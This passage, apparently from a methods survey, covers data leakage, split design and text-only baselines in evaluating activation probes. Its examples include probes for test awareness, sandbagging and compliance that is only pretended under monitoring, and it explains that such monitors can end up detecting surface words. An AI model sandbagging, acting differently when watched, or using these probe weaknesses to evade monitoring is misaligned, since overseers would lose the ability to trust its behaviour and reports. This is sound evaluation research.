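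An older study seems to show that grouping can raise the score. In *BERT in Plutarch's Shadows*, Yamshchikov, Tikhonov and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to attribute Ancient Greek sentences to their authors, hoping to learn who wrote three works once attributed to Plutarch. With 16 authors and a category for everyone else, the best classifier was right 80% of the time when the data were split by sentence, and 83.8% when each whole document was kept on one side of the split. The researchers took this as further evidence that splitting by sentence is valid.

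But the second test left out every author with only one document, which made the task much easier. Random guessing rose from 6% to 11.2% accuracy, and naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, rose from 43% to 75.8%. The easier task could easily hide a drop in accuracy caused by the stricter split. To isolate the effect of the split, the researchers would have had to repeat the split by sentence on the smaller set of authors.

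*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison between an ordinary split and one that keeps all variants of a problem together, using probes that detect corrupted reasoning in five models. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.003, and the grouped split scored higher in three models.

### What predicts the size of the effect

The effect of a row split depends on how many groups cross it, how far labels agree within a group, how much the probe can memorize and how strong the real signal is. A short formula shows how these conditions combine. Let s be the share of test rows that have a relative (another row from their group) in the training set. Let b be the probe's accuracy on those rows and a its accuracy on rows from new groups. Under a row split:

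accuracy = (1 − s) × a + s × b

Under a grouped split, all test rows come from new groups, so accuracy is about a. The difference is:

inflation = s × (b − a)

The formula assumes that rows with and without relatives are equally difficult. It is exact only for accuracy, but the same reasoning applies roughly to AUROC. In matched pairs with opposite labels, b can be close to zero, which makes the inflation negative.

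In Noël's data, s was tiny. At most ten of the 400 prompts had a copy in the set, so even perfect recall of those could hardly have changed the score. Rounding or a different assignment of prompts to folds could account for the 0.001 difference.

But a large s alone does not cause inflation. Jia and Mu had about three labeled continuations per question. If their sample kept that ratio, about 96% of test rows had a relative in training under the ungrouped five-fold split. Overlap was just as common in the reasoning traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, where the row split hardly changed the smaller model's AUROC either. In both cases, b must have been close to a.

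Grouping can change little when labels within a group disagree. Suppose two labels are equally common and a probe copies the label of another example in the same group. It will be right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the intraclass correlation of the label. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, ρ is 0.64, so copying gives 82% accuracy. If ρ is 0, copying gives 50%, however well the probe recognizes the group. This may explain the result in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. If each problem had both sound and corrupted variants, recognizing the problem would help little in predicting the label.

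Labels can also agree within groups without giving a probe much reason to recognize the groups. Jia and Mu's sample came largely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model ignored the inserted error 94.5% of the time. Most of these questions share the same label, so a probe gains little by remembering a particular one.

The effect of memorization is easiest to see when different methods use the same data. In Tong and colleagues' study of questions about scientists, the row split raised the AUROC of a small neural network by 14 to 19 points across three language models, but raised their own detector's AUROC by only 1 to 3 points.

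*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found a similar difference between methods that sort purchase records into categories. Letting identical item descriptions appear in both the training and test sets raised the accuracy of trained word-based classifiers in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. A method that stores only one average vector per category sometimes did slightly better under the grouped split. Always guessing the most common category gave nearly the same accuracy under both splits, as expected, because it ignores the text.

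Random splits can make more flexible models seem better than they are. In *Refnd* (2026), a study of biological sequences, a neural network's correlation with the correct values was 0.065 higher than a linear model's under a random split. The lead fell to 0.022 when similar sequences were better separated, and the linear model was slightly ahead under the strictest split.

Jia and Mu reduced the 10,752 numbers for each continuation to 128 before training, which limits what a linear probe can memorize about several hundred questions. But they also used a small neural network with more than 30,000 weights, so limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain their result.

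Finally, inflation is small when the signal is strong, because it cannot exceed s × (1 − a). If a probe gets 99% of new cases right, a row split can add at most one percentage point. The largest effects occurred where the grouped score was much lower, as with the hallucination detector HARP. A near-perfect score on a grouped split shows that something separates the classes in new groups too, but it doesn't show what that something is.

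### Words that give the label away

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one version mentioned a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. A language model judge then marked passages where the tested model's reasoning suggested that the user might be testing it, and passages where it did not. The test-awareness probe used the average activation over each passage and, for Qwen3-32B, correctly classified 95.1% of passages in the test set.

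*PRISM* audited this probe's data. Abdelnabi and Salem grouped the data by prompt when they split it, but their released code treats the two versions of a request as separate prompts, which is why *PRISM* found so many pairs divided between training and test. The code also adds some positive examples twice, which explains the 194 test examples with exact copies in training. These counts may not apply exactly to the published probe, because *PRISM* could not reproduce the published sizes of the training and test sets.

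Repairing the split lowered the accuracy of the audit's word-counting classifier only from 96.5% to 96.0%, about as much as the formula predicts. The 194 copies make up 14% of the test examples. If the classifier got all of them right and 96% of the others, the copies would add 0.14 × 4, or about 0.6 points, to the accuracy. Separating the partners seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the label depends on what the model wrote, so two versions of a request can have different labels.

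The larger problem, which repairing the split does not fix, is that the word counter did about as well as the probe. The counter's strongest features included "test", "hypothetical" and "testing", as expected, since the judge had selected the positive passages for expressing suspicion of a test. The probe may detect an internal representation of being tested, or just the presence of the word "testing", and its accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. Abdelnabi and Salem's main finding, that pushing activations along the probe's direction changes how the model responds to harmful requests, is a separate claim that the audit did not test.

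A text-only baseline like this one is the appropriate control when the words might reveal the label. The researcher trains it on the same examples, labels and grouped split as the probe. In Noël's 400 prompts, words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated evaluations, while "write" and "message" indicated real use, because the evaluations were multiple-choice questions and the real-use prompts were user requests. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so a length-only baseline would have missed the problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested probes directly and found that they responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalize to free-form prompts.

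The baseline also needs all the text that could have influenced the activations. In its own experiments, *PRISM* compared models' answers after they read that their conversation was private with their answers after they read that it was monitored. With each test query held out of training, probes on the compliant answers distinguished the two conditions with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.99 in two models. Text classifiers given only the answers reached at most 0.68. Because the classifiers lacked the statement about privacy or monitoring, this gap could be mistaken for evidence of a hidden state in which the model only pretends to comply.

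But the same kind of probe distinguished monitored from private refusals with an AUROC of 1.00. This comparison is useful because it repeats the whole analysis on answers that cannot be pretended compliance. The activations of an answer contain information about the prompt before it, so the probe only had to detect which prompt the model had read. A text baseline with access to the prompts would have separated the conditions easily.

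A high text-only score is a reason to test a probe on data without the textual cue, though it does not prove that the probe relies on the text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran such a test in *PARALLAX* with HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies both correct and hallucinated answers. Comparing the wording of the answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, and a probe on activations scored 0.96. When the language model wrote its own answers instead, the probe's score fell to 0.62.

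### Removing the words

Researchers can also remove the tokens that reveal a behavior and test the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) did this for probes that detect bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Filtering out textual evidence of the behavior, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

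Leaving out the rows for the telltale tokens is not enough, because activations at later positions also depend on those tokens. Deleting the words from the text and rerunning the model prevents this, but it may also change the behavior. Without the instruction to underperform, the model may stop underperforming, and the label "sandbagging" would then be wrong.

The ICML study also tested the probes on models trained to show a behavior without putting it into words. For bias, the AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. Part of the drop could come from the training itself, which may alter how a model represents a behavior as well as whether it mentions it.

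Removing words can also create a new cue. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC for detecting malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so this one still separated the classes but ranked them in reverse. The deletions may have changed malicious and harmless prompts differently. The study also compared malicious and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary, which requires no deletions.

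### New documents and new sources

A document-level split tests a probe on new documents, but only ones from the same sources as the training documents. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, measured how much this matters. They collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained probes on activations from seven embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, to predict each writer's level on a European scale from beginner to near-native.

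Each essay was one row, so even an ordinary split tested the probes on new essays. Under that split, the probes' average score was 0.587 on an agreement measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers held out a whole corpus for testing, the average fell to 0.379, a drop of about 35%. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' average lead over this baseline shrank from 0.14 to 0.04.

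A probe can narrow down an essay's level by identifying which corpus it came from. In the Italian corpus, 96% of essays are at two lower levels (A2 or B1), while in one of the English corpora, 76% are at B2 or above. The corpora also differ in their topics and in how raters assigned the levels.

Holding out a corpus often changes several things at once. For five of the seven languages, it also removed the only essays in that language, so some of the loss may come from the new language rather than the new source. An analyst could separate the two effects using English and Portuguese, which have two corpora each. A claim about learner corpora in general would rest on only nine groups, however many essays the corpora contain.

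Medical researchers also distinguish between testing a model on new patients and testing it at new hospitals. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends splitting by patient when several records come from one person, and holding out whole hospitals or devices when the model is meant to work at new ones. If a model scores well on mixed hospitals but poorly on a held-out one, that suggests it relied on differences between hospitals.

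Held-out sources can also help identify the features responsible. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a classifier for malicious prompts on SAE features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. A feature whose weight stays about the same probably captures something common to attacks. If the weight shrinks or changes sign, the feature is a dataset-specific shortcut, such as responding to the email formatting of the Enron collection.

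Researchers may need to hold out something other than a dataset, such as a kind of error. Jia and Mu's probe first scored 99.9% because a keyword rule had assigned labels that partly reflected which kind of error they had inserted. When a language model relabeled the ambiguous cases, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%, a far larger change than grouping produced. Splitting by question could not have revealed this problem, because the same few kinds of error recur across questions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested whether its probe relied on particular kinds of error by training it on four kinds and testing it on a fifth, which the probe still detected.

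In Noël's study, the variation that mattered came from the researcher's wording of the prompts. A common way to measure test awareness is to subtract a model's average activation on prompts that suggest real use from its average on prompts that announce an evaluation. The score measures how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël built 36 such directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models by pairing each of six evaluation wordings with each of six real-use wordings. Depending on the pair, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94.

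Noël also estimated how reliably such scores distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one combination of wordings, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.
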